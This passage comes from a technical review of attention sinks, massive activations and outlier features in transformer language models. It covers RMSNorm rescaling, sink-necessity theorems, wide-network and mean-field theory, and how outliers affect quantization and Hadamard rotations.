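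From these results, they develop a theory that models process text in three phases. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it while sinks limit further mixing, and the last layers refine it for prediction. They support this by showing that simple classifiers trained on the hidden states do best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth, but a classifier might do well there for reasons unrelated to the spike token. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar sequence in Evo, a model of DNA, where large values appeared and the effective rank fell at layer 11. Its classifiers did best at layer 10, just before the compression began.

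### Setting the scale of the other channels

The first two accounts are mainly about the first token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* also covers channels that are large at nearly every token. It calls these residual sinks, and they correspond to outlier features. A massive activation and a residual sink can share a channel. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, channel 1423 holds a massive activation at the first token and is unusually large at most other tokens.

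The paper proposes that these channels control the size of everything else through RMSNorm. Suppose that channel $c$ of a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ holds a share $r^2 = h_c^2/\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert^2$ of the squared length. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest magnitude among the learned gains, and assume that the gain on channel $c$ is at most $\epsilon\lambda_{\max}$ in magnitude. The root mean square of the output then satisfies

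$$\lVert \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) \rVert_{\text{rms}} \le \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

Normalisation fixes the vector's total squared length. The outlier accounts for a share $r^2$ of it, and the tiny gain $\epsilon$ on the outlier's coordinate removes most of that share from the output. If $r^2 = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.004$, the output is at most about a tenth as large as it could be without the outlier. A model could therefore scale a token's whole vector by changing one number.

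The assumption of a tiny gain holds in at least one large model. In a mixture-of-experts model with about 24 billion weights, channel 304 was large at nearly every token, and its gain fell as low as 0.004 while most other gains stayed near 1. The small gain plays a role similar to the short value vector of an attention sink, because in both cases the large component adds to a shared denominator but contributes little to the output.

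The inequality shows that a model could rescale its vectors this way, but not that it needs to. For evidence that it needs to, the paper compares models with 2 billion weights, trained on 120 billion tokens.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 or 10 | – | Training failed |
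| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| DynamicTanh and gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
| DynamicTanh with gates on attention and after each DynamicTanh | 53 | 1.969 |

A low cap ruins training in the standard model but not in the gated one, which suggests that the gate partly serves the same function as the large values. The DynamicTanh results also support this, since most of the damage disappears once gates provide another way to rescale.

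*A Unified View* concludes that this rescaling is essential for stable training and good performance, but other groups' results make that doubtful. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that DynamicTanh left perplexity essentially unchanged, and He and colleagues removed the usual normalisation layers with little or no loss in performance. Training settings may explain the difference. In *A Unified View*, the plain DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at the lowest learning rate tried, about a ninth of the standard model's. The paper does not settle why a network would need to rescale its vectors.

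### Tasks that softmax attention cannot solve without a sink

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker, whose value vector is very short. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, formalises this kind of behaviour as a task. Each text has a marker at the start, one trigger token at a random later position, and ordinary tokens elsewhere. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of all tokens after the marker up to and including the trigger.

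The main theorem covers a single softmax attention layer. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$A_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every position } i \text{ other than the trigger},$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the texts. A model that solves the task well enough must therefore put nearly all its attention on the marker whenever it has nothing to output.

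The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary token receives a share $\gamma$ of the attention at a position where the output must be nearly zero. Its value vector must then be tiny, of order $\eta/\gamma$. Other tokens cannot be relied on to cancel a larger one, because the model must also output zero on shorter texts, where the softmax gives the same token at least as much weight. The same bound would hold for a range of tokens, including two, $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$, that differ clearly in one channel.

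Placing each of them between the marker and the same trigger gives two texts whose correct outputs differ by $(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}')/2$. But both value vectors are nearly zero, so the model's outputs can differ only along the direction of the trigger's value vector. The proof uses a channel where this cannot produce the required difference, so the model must make a large error on at least one of the two texts.

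Ran-Milo proves a weaker result for models with several layers. When the trigger comes at position 3 or later, at least one layer must have a sink in which one or more positions, other than the marker and the trigger, attend to the marker. A third theorem covers ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to add up to one. It shows that a single ReLU attention layer can solve the task exactly with no attention on the marker. In experiments on the same task, trained softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models did not.

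These theorems assume attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward blocks, residual connections or normalisation. They also assume that separate channels identify the marker, the trigger and the ordinary tokens, and that the marker has no other content. Ran-Milo gives no formula for $\eta$, so one cannot check whether a real head is accurate enough for the theorem to apply. The main argument extends to any attention whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and never rise when the text gains a token. The theorem does not cover gated attention or a softmax with an added term in its denominator, because both let a head output almost nothing without a sink.

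With attention residuals, each layer reads a softmax-weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that, in LLaMA-3.2-1B, this second softmax made both the sinks and the outliers stronger. One would expect this if normalisation causes the concentration.

### Where the accounts disagree

In all of these accounts, a sink or outlier can be useful because of its effect on other values, even if its own content contributes almost nothing. The accounts differ on whether sinks and massive activations depend on each other. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute both sinks and compression to spikes. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with sinks and no large spikes, and one with very large spikes but few sinks. Ran-Milo's task requires a sink but no large activation.

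Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks or the reverse. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that attention sinks concentrate the training gradient on the sink token, and that massive activations are a response to this. Such a response could work through RMSNorm, whose derivative shrinks in proportion to $1/\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$, so a longer vector passes less gradient back through the normalisation. The removal experiments in Llama-3-8B show that the trained model needs the spike to form its sinks, but they cannot show which came first in training.

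OpenAI's gpt-oss would be a useful test because its attention heads have a learned sink term but no matching learned value vector. *A Unified View* reports that both sinks and massive activations disappear from the model's real tokens. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both at the start-of-text marker in the 20-billion-parameter version, and Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in gpt-oss. *A Unified View* averaged its measurements over all layers, which could hide a pattern that appears in only some of them.

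*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) described the purpose of sinks as still unsettled. One view is that a sink is an empty position for heads with nothing to attend to, and the other is that the model stores information there for later use. The second view is implausible for a start-of-text marker, which has no earlier text to store, but it could hold for a full stop.

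### What a shared denominator does to coupling

The strength of the coupling within a token can be calculated exactly. Let $y_i$ be the output of RMSNorm for channel $i$, leaving out the learned gain. For two different channels $i$ and $k$,

$$\frac{\partial \ln |y_i|}{\partial \ln |h_k|} = -\frac{h_k^2}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert^2}.$$

If channel $k$ grows by 1%, every other output shrinks by about 1% multiplied by channel $k$'s share of the squared length. With 4,096 equal channels, that is about 0.0002%. In the example vector, the entry of 2557 accounts for 74% of the squared length, so the same change shrinks every other output by 0.74%. This large entry violates weak coupling, because its effect on the other channels does not depend on how many there are.

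But the violation takes a simple form, because the outlier changes all the other channels by the same factor. One extra number per token is therefore enough to describe its effect. For massive activations this number is nearly constant, since replacing them with their means does no harm. The rescaling account requires this number to vary between tokens, because a learned gain could supply a constant factor without any outlier. It therefore predicts that replacing outlier features with their means would do harm. *A Unified View* provides indirect support. It added gates after RMSNorm and found that one gate per token reduced the outliers about as much as one per channel, although it improved prediction less.

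Softmax couples tokens in the same way. If a sink receives a share $a$ of a head's attention and its score rises by a small amount $s$, every other weight falls by a fraction of about $as$. But the sink also leaves only $1-a$ of the attention for the other tokens. On the over-mixing account, ordinary tokens stay weakly coupled to one another because they depend strongly on one nearly constant token. If that account is right, removing the concentration without a gate or other substitute could take a model further from the conditions for simple aggregate laws.

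## Wide-network theory when a few components dominate

Theories of wide neural networks describe what happens as the number of channels grows without limit. A specific step in their proofs requires each part to be small, so we can locate where a massive activation would cause problems.

### The averaging step behind Gaussian limits

The simplest theory concerns a network before training, when its weights are still random. Radford Neal worked out the case of one hidden layer in the 1990s. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, set out the argument step by step. If the hidden layer has $d$ units with values $g_j$, then output unit $i$ is

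$$f_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{ij}\,\phi(g_j) + b_i,$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and the weights and biases are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. For fixed hidden values, $f_i$ is exactly normal, with variance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi(g_j)^2.$$

The hidden values are independent draws from one distribution, so the average of their squares approaches a constant as $d$ grows. The variance then no longer depends on any particular unit. The same argument for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ gives the covariance of the outputs:

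$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(g(x))\,\phi(g(x'))\big].$$

The infinitely wide network is therefore a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The function $K$ describes it completely.

If the weights are not normal but have finite variance, the central limit theorem still makes each unit's weighted sum approach a normal distribution as the network widens. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2022), in *Deep Stable neural networks*, explain that the standard theorem is enough for deep networks if the layers widen one at a time. If all layers widen together, the units in a layer are slightly dependent because they share the previous layer, and the proof needs a more elaborate version of the theorem.

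A massive activation would keep the squares from averaging out. In the example vector used earlier, with entries of 2557 and −1507 and 4,094 entries of magnitude 0.5, the two large entries make up more than 99.9% of the sum of squares, so adding more ordinary units would hardly stabilize it. The output can also stop being normally distributed. If each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability and there is no bias, the output clusters tightly around four values, ±16.4 and ±63.5. With normally distributed weights, the output is still normal, but its covariance across texts changes. Two texts with the same two large entries would produce almost perfectly correlated outputs, whatever the other 4,094 channels contained.

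Random networks of this kind do not produce such vectors. The largest of 4,096 independent normal values is typically just under four standard deviations from zero and accounts for about 0.35% of the squared length, compared with 74% for the entry of 2557. He and colleagues report that kurtosis rose by more than four orders of magnitude during training in models with 768 channels. This is impossible under their definition, which limits kurtosis to between 1 and 768, so they may have plotted the excess over 1. Either way, the concentration developed during training, which the theorems about random weights do not cover.

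Even before training, the infinite-width limit can be a poor predictor of how a finite network behaves. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (Philipp, 2021) identifies a property called Gaussian stability as a prerequisite, besides width, for mean-field theory to predict well in practice.

### What maximal-update scaling requires of each channel

Theories of training have two main infinite-width limits, which Simon and colleagues call lazy and rich. In the lazy limit, training changes the output substantially but barely moves each hidden value. A massive activation is a very large change in a hidden value, so it cannot form in this limit.

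The rich limit divides the network's output by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, so the weights must move further to fit the data, and the hidden values change. Yang and Hu (2021) extended this idea to deep networks in their Maximal Update Parameterization, a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates as width increases. The rules are meant to let every layer learn as much as possible without its values growing without bound. Each channel's typical size must stay of order one, neither growing nor shrinking with $d$. In the limit, the channels must also behave like draws from a common distribution, so that averages over them approach fixed values.

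One step of gradient descent shows why both requirements matter. Suppose that a layer computes $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mathbf{y}$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\mathbf{W}$ by $-\eta\,\boldsymbol{\delta}\mathbf{h}^\top$. For another input $\mathbf{h}'$, the output then changes by

$$\Delta\mathbf{y} = -\eta\,\boldsymbol{\delta}\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}'), \qquad \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}' = \sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j h'_j \approx d\,\mathbb{E}[hh'].$$

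The approximation on the right is the averaging step. Under this approximation, the dot product grows in proportion to $d$, and the scaling rules compensate for this factor.

Part of this calculation still holds with RMSNorm, which fixes the squared length of each token's vector at $d$, so the dot product of a vector with itself has the right size even for a spike token. But a channel that holds a share $r^2$ of the squared length has the value $r\sqrt{d}$ after normalisation. For the entry of 2557, this is 55 at a width of 4,096, and it would be 110 at four times the width if the share stayed the same, so the channel is not of order one. Two channels also determine nearly all of the dot product of two spike tokens, so it is no longer an average over many channels.

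The mismatch is different with Adam, which most language models use. Early in training, Adam moves each weight by roughly $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. If one token determined the direction of every weight's change, that token's output would change by about $\eta\sum_j |h_j|$. The sum is about 3,270 for a normalised vector with 4,096 channels and normally distributed entries. It is about 132 for the example vector, roughly 25 times smaller. A learning rate that suits ordinary tokens would therefore move the spike token's output much less. The ratio would differ in real training, where each step combines gradients from many tokens.

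None of this contradicts the theorems, which hold the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity. In *Mean field sequence*, a blog post from the research group Principles of Intelligence, Dmitry and Lauren note that the rigorous results need widths that are enormous compared with the training data, and that no real model is that wide. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, for example, trained Llama-style models with 4,096 attention dimensions for 5,000 steps, so the width was smaller than the number of steps.

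Whether the theory would become accurate at greater widths depends on how the spikes scale. If the two spikes in the example vector kept their size while the number of ordinary channels, with magnitude 0.5, increased, the ordinary channels would hold half of the squared length only at a width of about 35 million. If the spikes kept a fixed share of the squared length, the ordinary channels' share would not grow at any width. We can't tell from the released models which case applies, because their peak values don't change consistently with model size.

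### Limits with heavy-tailed weights

Wide-network theory already has a case in which individual parts never become negligible. It replaces normal weights with weights from a stable distribution, defined by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{itS}\big] = e^{-\sigma^\alpha |t|^\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 2.$$

The exponent $\alpha = 2$ gives the normal distribution, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the Cauchy distribution. For any $\alpha$ below 2, the variance is infinite, and the probability of a value larger than $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$. The sum of $d$ independent copies has the same shape as one copy, but its scale is $d^{1/\alpha}$ times as large. The network therefore has to divide its sums by $d^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$.

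With this change, much of the earlier argument still works. For fixed hidden values, Favaro and colleagues show that $f_i$ has a stable distribution whose scale $s$ satisfies

$$s^\alpha = \sigma_b^\alpha + \sigma_w^\alpha\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}|\phi(g_j)|^\alpha.$$

The average on the right again approaches a constant. Lindeberg's condition cannot apply because the variance is infinite, but the network still has an exact limit, which is a stable process instead of a Gaussian one. A formula gives the scale of this process layer by layer.

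Under this law, one weight can contribute about as much as all the others combined. If every hidden value is 1 and the weights are standard normal, the largest weight typically contributes about 0.06 to the scaled sum at a width of 4,096 and 0.005 at a width of one million. With standard Cauchy weights, it typically contributes about 0.92 at any large width, while the whole sum has a median magnitude of 1. According to Favaro and colleagues, Neal saw these large individual contributions as a way for single units to represent "hidden features".

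*α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-Tailed Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to a wide class of symmetric weight distributions with the same kind of tail. Apart from the overall scale, the limit depends only on the exponent $\alpha$, which may differ between layers. Units in the same layer depend on one another through the previous layer, but this dependence averages out as the width grows. An aggregate law can therefore still hold when a few components dominate, though its form may change.

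The stable limit is still a poor model of massive activations because it describes random weights before training. Favaro and colleagues cite evidence that training makes weights heavy-tailed, but trained weights are not independent draws. Their 2022 theorem also requires $\phi$ to grow more slowly than a linear function, which excludes the common ReLU function. The gated feed-forward block in Llama models is even further from meeting this condition, because its output can grow with the square of its input.

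LLaMA2-7B also differs from a stable network in where its large values appear. They appear in the same two channels at one or two tokens, whereas in a stable network they can appear anywhere, because every channel has the same heavy-tailed distribution at every token. The ranking given earlier for this model is also rough evidence against a single stable distribution. In the tail of such a distribution, the value should fall by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in rank. The measured values fell 57-fold from the 1st to the 10th, only about fourfold from the 10th to the 100th, and then almost tenfold from the 100th to about the 400th.

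### Kurtosis and similarity between inputs

Other parts of the theory could help explain why concentration appears during training. One is signal propagation, the study of how the similarity between different inputs changes as they pass through the layers. An exact identity from He and colleagues connects it to outlier features.

Let the rows of $\mathbf{X}$ be the hidden states of $T$ tokens with $d$ channels, scaled so that the mean squared entry is 1. The matrix $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$ contains the dot products between tokens, and $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$ contains those between channels. The squared entries of the two matrices have the same sum. Separating the diagonal of the channel matrix gives

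$$T^2 d\,\kappa + \sum_{i \ne j}\big(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}\big)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b}\big(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top\big)_{ab}^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the channels' root-mean-square values over all tokens. If the tokens have equal length, the right-hand side is $Td^2$ when they are all perpendicular and $T^2d^2$ when they are identical. As tokens become more alike, the left-hand side must therefore grow, and one way for it to grow is through higher kurtosis.

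He and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not fully rigorous, because correlations between channels could grow instead of kurtosis. For example, with two tokens and two channels, the kurtosis is 2 if both tokens are $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and 1 if both are $(1, 1)$. The tokens are equally similar in each case, and both sides of the identity equal 16, so only the orientation of the vectors relative to the channels differs. Adam treats the channels as special directions, which might explain why similarity tends to appear as kurtosis. He and colleagues did find that the connection depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately.

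For token vectors of equal length, dropping the correlation term from the identity shows that kurtosis cannot exceed $d$ times the average squared cosine similarity between tokens. With 4,096 channels, a kurtosis of 600 requires that average to be at least about 0.15. Strong outlier features therefore require some similarity between tokens, but similarity does not guarantee outlier features.

In a model with 1.2 billion weights, He and colleagues found that the layer with the highest kurtosis (above 1,000) also had the highest average similarity (above 0.8). Both peaked at about the same time in training. Scaling down each block's contribution to the residual stream improved signal propagation and reduced the outliers. This supports a link, but the intervention changed both quantities, so it does not show which causes the other.

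A single spike token can also raise the kurtosis without making other tokens alike. If the example vector is the first of 1,024 tokens and every entry of the others is 0.5 or −0.5 at random, the kurtosis is about 2,000, although the other 1,023 tokens are unrelated. The strict limit does not apply because the tokens have very different lengths. One such token could not produce the average similarity of 0.8 in He and colleagues' result, so many tokens must have shared a large component.

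### A bulk and a few large directions

Random-matrix theory has a standard way to handle data in which a few directions are much larger than the rest. In the spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone introduced in 2001, the data have variance 1 in every direction except for a fixed number of special directions. Take one special direction with variance $\ell$, and suppose that there are $T$ samples with $d$ channels each. Write $c = d/T$. When both $d$ and $T$ are large, most eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix lie between

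$$(1-\sqrt{c})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (1+\sqrt{c})^2.$$

They form the bulk, which follows a fixed law whatever the special direction is. If $\ell$ is greater than $1+\sqrt{c}$, one further eigenvalue separates from the bulk and settles near

$$\ell\left(1 + \frac{c}{\ell-1}\right).$$

The squared cosine between its direction and the true one is then

$$\frac{1 - c/(\ell-1)^2}{1 + c/(\ell-1)}.$$

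If $\ell$ is below the threshold, the special direction cannot be distinguished from the bulk. With $c = 0.5$, the bulk extends from about 0.09 to 2.91. A direction with variance 10 produces an eigenvalue of about 10.6, and the squared cosine is 0.94. A theory of this kind treats a few large directions individually and averages over the rest, as Gabaix did with large firms.

The first token of LLaMA2-7B easily passes the basic test. If its two largest channels rise and fall together, they form one direction with about 74,000 times the variance of an ordinary channel, based on the standard deviations that Sun and colleagues measured. The threshold for 100 texts and 4,096 channels is only 7.4. The formula gives a squared cosine above 0.999, so 100 texts would be enough to identify the direction almost perfectly.

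But covariance measures only variation around the mean, and fixing massive activations at their means barely affects predictions. For many purposes, a constant vector may therefore be enough to model the spike, and it is simpler than a spiked covariance model.

The fit is less certain for the rest of the hidden state. The basic model assumes that ordinary channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is unlikely in a trained network. LLaMA2-13B also has 25 outlier features, which complicate the fit further. If the sizes of the directions decline gradually, no clear boundary separates the dominant ones from the bulk.

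The theory must also predict how the spike affects the other tokens. If a head has a fixed sink key $\mathbf{k}_s$ and token $i$ has query $\mathbf{q}_i$, the sink's share of the attention is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_s}}{e^{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_s} + Z_i},$$

where $Z_i$ is the sum of the corresponding exponentials for the other tokens, and the usual scaling by head size is part of the key. If an average over ordinary tokens predicts $Z_i$ well, the theory needs just two extra vectors for each head, the sink's fixed key and its fixed value vector, apart from a correction for position.

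### Mean-field models of attention

Mathematicians have developed several theories in which the parts of an attention layer behave like particles in a gas. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, treats each token as a point $\mathbf{x}_i$ on a sphere of radius one and replaces the sequence of layers with continuous time:

$$\dot{\mathbf{x}}_i = \mathbf{P}_i\sum_{j=1}^{T} A_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{\beta\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}}.$$

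Here $\mathbf{P}_i$ removes the part of the motion that would change the length of $\mathbf{x}_i$, and a larger $\beta$ makes attention more selective. In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. If $\beta$ is large, they can first form several clusters that last for an exponentially long time.

This model has no attention sink. Each token has a weight of $1/T$ in the population, no causal mask gives the first token a special position, and no feed-forward block can create a spike. The closest feature appears when Rigollet normalises only the inputs to attention, as Llama models do. A token's direction then changes at a speed inversely proportional to its length. The example vector is about 93 times longer than a vector whose entries all have magnitude 0.5, so the same pull would turn it about 93 times more slowly. This agrees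 with the nearly constant direction of the spike token in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. But attention in the model depends only on direction, so a longer token does not receive more attention.

With a causal mask, the first token would attend only to itself and would never move. If all the other tokens still converged to one point, that point would have to be the first token's starting position. The first token would then determine the outcome, even though its share of the tokens would shrink to zero as the text grew. A theory that kept only the distribution of tokens would therefore omit the first token.

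A sink's share of attention also depends on text length. In the earlier example, a sink with a score 10 higher than those of 1,000 other tokens received 96% of the attention. Its share would be 41% with 32,000 other tokens and 2% with one million. As the number of tokens $T$ grows, the share falls towards zero unless the sink's score advantage grows with the logarithm of $T$. Rigollet studies this kind of growth by setting $\beta = \gamma\ln T$, a scaling that he attributes to several long-context systems, including Qwen. If the dot product between a query and a favoured token exceeds all the others by $\delta$, that token has $T^{\gamma\delta}$ times the weight of each of the roughly $T$ ordinary tokens. It keeps a share of the attention in the limit only if $\gamma\delta$ is at least 1.

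Rigollet applies this scaling to a token's attention to itself, not to a sink. If every pair of tokens has a dot product of $\rho$, a token's advantage in attending to itself is $1-\rho$. A single attention layer makes all its outputs point in the same direction when $\gamma(1-\rho)$ is below 1, and leaves the tokens' directions unchanged when it is above 1. The same calculation suggests that a mean-field theory could include a sink if the sink's score increased fast enough with text length.

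Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training*, let the number of attention heads go to infinity instead of the number of tokens. They study a single causal attention layer without residual connections, normalisation or a feed-forward block, and average the outputs of its $N$ heads. If each head's output has size at most $B$, each head contributes at most $B/N$ to the average, so no single head can dominate when $N$ is large.

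They prove that the best possible loss with $N$ heads exceeds the best loss in the infinite limit by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Their proof gives a constant of $4B$, so the bound for 32 heads is about $0.7B$, too loose to be very informative about a typical layer. Their training results also compare finite and infinite models only over a fixed period. The setup does not designate any token as a sink, although the causal mask lets every token attend to the first. A dominant token would fit this theory better than a dominant head, because the number of tokens stays fixed while the number of heads grows.

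Dmitry and Lauren treat neurons as the particles. The whole population forms a background that determines each neuron's statistical behaviour, and the neurons together must reproduce that background. The approach requires that removing any one neuron barely changes the loss. They compare a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery, which responds to the economy but has little effect on it. Gabaix's large firms are an exception because each is big enough to affect the economy.

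Dmitry and Lauren illustrate the idea with a wide two-layer network. After training it, they trained 2,048 new neurons independently, each responding only to the fixed background of the finished network. Together, the new neurons had almost the same distribution as the original ones and gave a similar loss. With the wrong background, the distributions did not match. Dmitry and Lauren say that the theory also works for deeper networks but is best suited to shallow mechanisms. Their introduction does not include an attention sink or a dominant neuron.

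A massive activation at the first token could still fit the idea of a background. Dmitry and Lauren also describe systems in which a large body affects a small one but hardly reacts to it, as the sun affects a planet. Later tokens likewise cannot affect the first token, so it could be part of the background for all of them. The neurons that create the massive activation are harder to include. Deleting a few rows of weights in one early block severely damaged Llama-3-8B, so a theory would have to describe those neurons individually and treat only the others as a population.

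## Testing aggregate laws on models that have outliers

The averages used in wide-network theory may not be reliable when a few components dominate, so experiments are needed to find which simple laws still hold in real models. Rounding error is a good first test because every number in a model contributes a little of it and the usual analysis relies on averaging.

### Rounding errors that don't average out

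Quantization stores numbers in few bits by rounding each one to the nearest point on a grid. If the values spread over many grid points, the error is about equally likely to lie anywhere between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the step of the grid. Its standard deviation is then $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$. When a row $\mathbf{w}$ of a weight matrix multiplies the rounded vector, independent errors partly cancel, and the output has an error with standard deviation

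$$\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{12}}.$$

This is a simple aggregate law, since it needs only the step and the length of the row.

A single outlier can break it, because the 127 steps that an 8-bit grid has on each side of zero must cover the largest value. In the example vector used earlier, with entries of 2557 and −1507 and 4,094 entries of magnitude 0.5, the step is $2557/127 \approx 20$. Every value smaller than about 10 in magnitude rounds to zero, including all 4,094 small entries. Their errors are no longer random noise, because each error is the size of the entry itself. Yet the total squared error is only about 0.01% of the vector's squared length, so an overall measure of accuracy would barely change.

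How much this matters depends on which values share a grid. If a spike token has its own grid, the damage may be slight, because later blocks rely mostly on its large channels. If all tokens share one grid, the spike token makes it coarser for the others too. After RMSNorm, the spike token's largest value is about 55, while a typical value at an ordinary token is about 1. An 8-bit grid then has steps of 0.43, which is coarse but usable. A 4-bit grid, with seven steps on each side of zero, has steps of about 7.9 and rounds nearly every ordinary value to zero. Outlier features are harder to isolate because they are large at many tokens, so they make the grid coarser even when each token has its own.

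### Rotating the channels

A Hadamard rotation mixes the channels before rounding. For two channels, it replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Repeating this pattern for 4,096 channels gives a matrix whose entries are all $\pm 1/64$. Its rows are perpendicular and have length one, so the rotation preserves the length of every vector.

In the example, the two large entries reinforce each other in half of the new channels and partly cancel in the other half. The new magnitudes are therefore about

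$$\frac{2557+1507}{64} = 63.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2557-1507}{64} \approx 16.4.$$

If the small entries have random signs, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each new channel. Only the last row of the table includes this noise.

| | Original channels | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | 2557 | 63.5 |
| Step of an 8-bit grid | 20 | 0.5 |
| Participation ratio | 1.6 | 2,300 |
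| Length of the vector | 2,968 | 2,968 |
| Typical error in a small entry, after rotating back | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The small entries now survive with an error of about 30% instead of vanishing.

A network can use the rotated channels without changing its output. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the rotation, the next weight matrix can absorb its inverse:

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{R}^\top)(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{h}).$$

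RMSNorm does not interfere with rotating the coordinates once the weights have absorbed its learned gain, because its scaling depends only on the vector's length. Concentration in channels therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and two networks that compute exactly the same function can have participation ratios of 1.6 and 2,300.

The rotation does not remove concentration in tokens. The spike token's vector still has a length of nearly 3,000, compared with 32 for a token whose entries all have magnitude 0.5. The queries and keys also stay the same, so an attention sink receives as much attention as before. A similar rotation that mixed tokens would generally change the network's output, because RMSNorm and the feed-forward block process each token separately.

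Even for channels, the rotation does not restore the conditions for averaging. If the two largest activations of LLaMA2-7B grow and shrink together by their usual 5.5%, all the rotated channels do too. In the half with magnitudes near 63.5, this shared movement has a standard deviation of about 3.5, while the small entries add independent movement of only 0.5. The magnitudes of any two of these channels therefore have a correlation of about 0.98. The rotation stops any single channel from dominating the variance, but it makes the channels strongly correlated, which also violates the conditions for averaging.

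### What engineers do about outliers

Quantization methods have dealt with outliers in three main ways. LLM.int8() (2022) keeps the outlier channels in 16 bits and the rest in 8. In the example, this would take an average of 8.004 bits per entry and allow a step of 0.004 for the small entries. SmoothQuant (2022) divides the large activation channels by constants and multiplies the matching weights by the same constants, which makes the activations easier to quantize and the weights somewhat harder. QuaRot (2024) rotates the residual stream by multiplying the neighbouring weights by Hadamard matrices.

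*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys 200 works on this subject. According to Jokar, storing outlier channels separately never became the main approach because they need their own, slower path through the hardware. Most competitive research methods for 4-bit models now begin with a rotation or a similar transformation, but many large mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 do not use one.

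The survey also reports that, in general, a random rotation reduces the ratio between a vector's largest and typical values from order $\sqrt{d}$ to order $\sqrt{\ln d}$. With 4,096 channels, the ratio falls from as much as 64 to roughly 4. It ends up even lower in the example because that vector has only two large entries, which are similar in size.

Concentration can help compression. The older methods behind JPEG try to concentrate a signal in a few coordinates and then spend more bits on those. Jokar shows that spreading the signal out is better when all coordinates must share one scale and use the same number of bits. The failure in the example therefore comes from the vector and the number format together.

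Floating-point formats have finer steps near zero, so a large value harms small ones less, and rotation helps less. Jokar reports, without explaining why, that in the 4-bit format MXFP4, rotating all the channels together gives much worse results than rotating them in small blocks. Floating-point formats also have a maximum value. Owen and colleagues found that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the limit of the common 16-bit format, about 65,500, and became infinite.

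Experiments confirm that rotation can greatly reduce the damage from quantisation. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reduced activations to an average of three bits. Median perplexity rose from 21.6 to 1,310.6 with the original channels, but only to 33.1 with randomly rotated ones. Another version kept the directions that mattered most to the loss at high precision. Its perplexity was 324.3, and it scored 0.007 on an induction test, which measures whether a model can continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The rotated version scored 0.980. Keeping a few important directions at high precision is therefore not enough if they are chosen only by their effect on average loss.

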